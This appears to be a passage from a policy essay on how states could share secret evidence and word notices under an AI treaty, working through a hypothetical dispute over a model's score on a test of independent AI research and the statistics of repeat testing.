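The draft by Scher and colleagues provides some of the means for a limited audience to examine secret evidence. Its technical body could hold closed sessions on a disputed matter, and its staff could inspect training code and data under supervision, without removing anything from the site. The body could give parties summaries of test results and publish details if its head thought this necessary to prevent human extinction. But it would have to pass everything it received to the United States and China. If the United States accused China, China would therefore receive the secret evidence and could work out from it how the Americans had obtained it.

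The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for some determinations than for others. A state that claims its own model is below the trigger can show inspectors the model, and its main risk is that they leak commercial secrets. A state that accuses a rival may have to reveal a source to the government it was spying on. It could show the evidence to neutral experts instead, but intelligence services commonly share material on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on, sometimes not even to a body that oversees the recipient. Under such a condition, an expert who found the evidence worthless might be unable to tell anyone why.

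A state could also warn its rival privately. According to War on the Rocks, President Obama used the hotline to Moscow in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The United States or China could use their incident channel to send a similar warning about a test result. The rival could then halt quietly, without the embarrassment of a public accusation, but the accuser would have put nothing on record that others could hold it to.

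A treaty could combine public and secret reasons. The state would publish the rule, the type of evidence and the condition for ending its measure. It would give the evidence to a panel, which could state publicly whether the evidence supported the claim. The state could also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the file became public years later, readers could check that officials had not altered it to strengthen their case.

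### A bare notice and a structured one

Suppose State A and State B have each agreed to stop training larger models if one of its own models scores 50 per cent or more on a test of independent AI research. Each run of the test draws 150 tasks from a sealed collection. If one state finds that the other has reached that score and kept training, it may stop selling the other state AI chips. State A tests State B's newest model through the service that State B's companies sell abroad, and the model completes 84 tasks, or 56 per cent. With 150 tasks the margin of error is about 8 points, so the model's true success rate is probably between 48 and 64 per cent.

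State A could send a notice like this one:

> State A has determined that State B has met the condition in Article 6. State A is taking appropriate measures to protect its security and will keep the situation under review.

It could also send this one:

> Article 6 requires a party to stop training larger models once one of its models scores 50 per cent or more on the agreed test. State A's testing institute ran the test, with 150 tasks, on State B's model from 2 to 6 March. The model completed 84 tasks, or 56 per cent, with a margin of error of 8 points either way, so its true score could be below 50 per cent. State B has not stopped training larger models. State A will suspend exports of AI chips to State B from 10 March and is taking no other measure. It will resume exports within seven days if State B stops training larger models, or if the laboratory named in Annex 2 repeats the test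 once, on the same model with 150 new tasks, and the score is below 50 per cent.

State B asks for the repeat test. This time the model completes 70 of the 150 tasks, or 47 per cent.

| After the repeat test | The bare notice | The structured notice |
|---|---|---|
| Does State A have to resume exports? | No, it never said what would end its measures | Yes, within seven days |
| Can it now rely on something else, such as an intelligence report? | Yes, because it named no evidence | Only by sending a new notice |
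| Can it add further measures? | Yes, if it calls them appropriate | Only by sending a new notice |
| What can State B show if nothing changes? | That a later test gave a lower score | That State A missed a deadline it had set itself |

State A's promise might bind it legally. The ICJ held in the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974 that France had bound itself by publicly announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

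The structured notice also commits State A to resuming exports, a decision that the evidence only partly supports. Two runs on the same model would differ by this much about one time in ten through chance alone. The combined result is 154 tasks out of 300, or 51 per cent, which is still above the trigger. An observer with no earlier opinion about the model should have put the chance that its true rate was at least 50 per cent at about 93 per cent after the first run and about 68 per cent after both, so the model has probably reached the trigger.

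State A could have avoided this by promising to resume exports only if the combined score fell below 50 per cent. Exports would then have resumed only if the model completed 65 or fewer of the 150 new tasks (43 per cent). With 70, the suspension would have continued. The combined score would also protect State A against repeated testing. If the model's true completion rate is 56 per cent, a single new run has about a 6 per cent chance of scoring below 50 per cent. If State B could ask for ten runs and choose the lowest score, the chance would be nearly one in two.

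The bare notice leaves State A free to choose its rule after the repeat test. It can then cite the combined score to keep the suspension, and its argument will be statistically respectable. But nobody can tell whether it would have used the combined score if that had favoured State B. If the first run had given 47 per cent and the second 56, a government that wanted to punish State B could have said that only the latest test counted. Stating a rule before the repeat test removes that choice, which restrains State A even if it picked the rule for selfish reasons.

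State A's chip makers could cite the seven days to press it to keep its word, since they are losing sales, and so could allies that joined the suspension because of the notice. If State A mainly wants to slow its rival, it might resume exports on the seventh day and announce a new suspension on the eighth. It would then need another test or clause to justify the suspension, and the second notice would be harder to believe than the first. A government that foresaw this would prefer to send the bare notice from the start, and it could do so if the treaty asked only for a legal conclusion.
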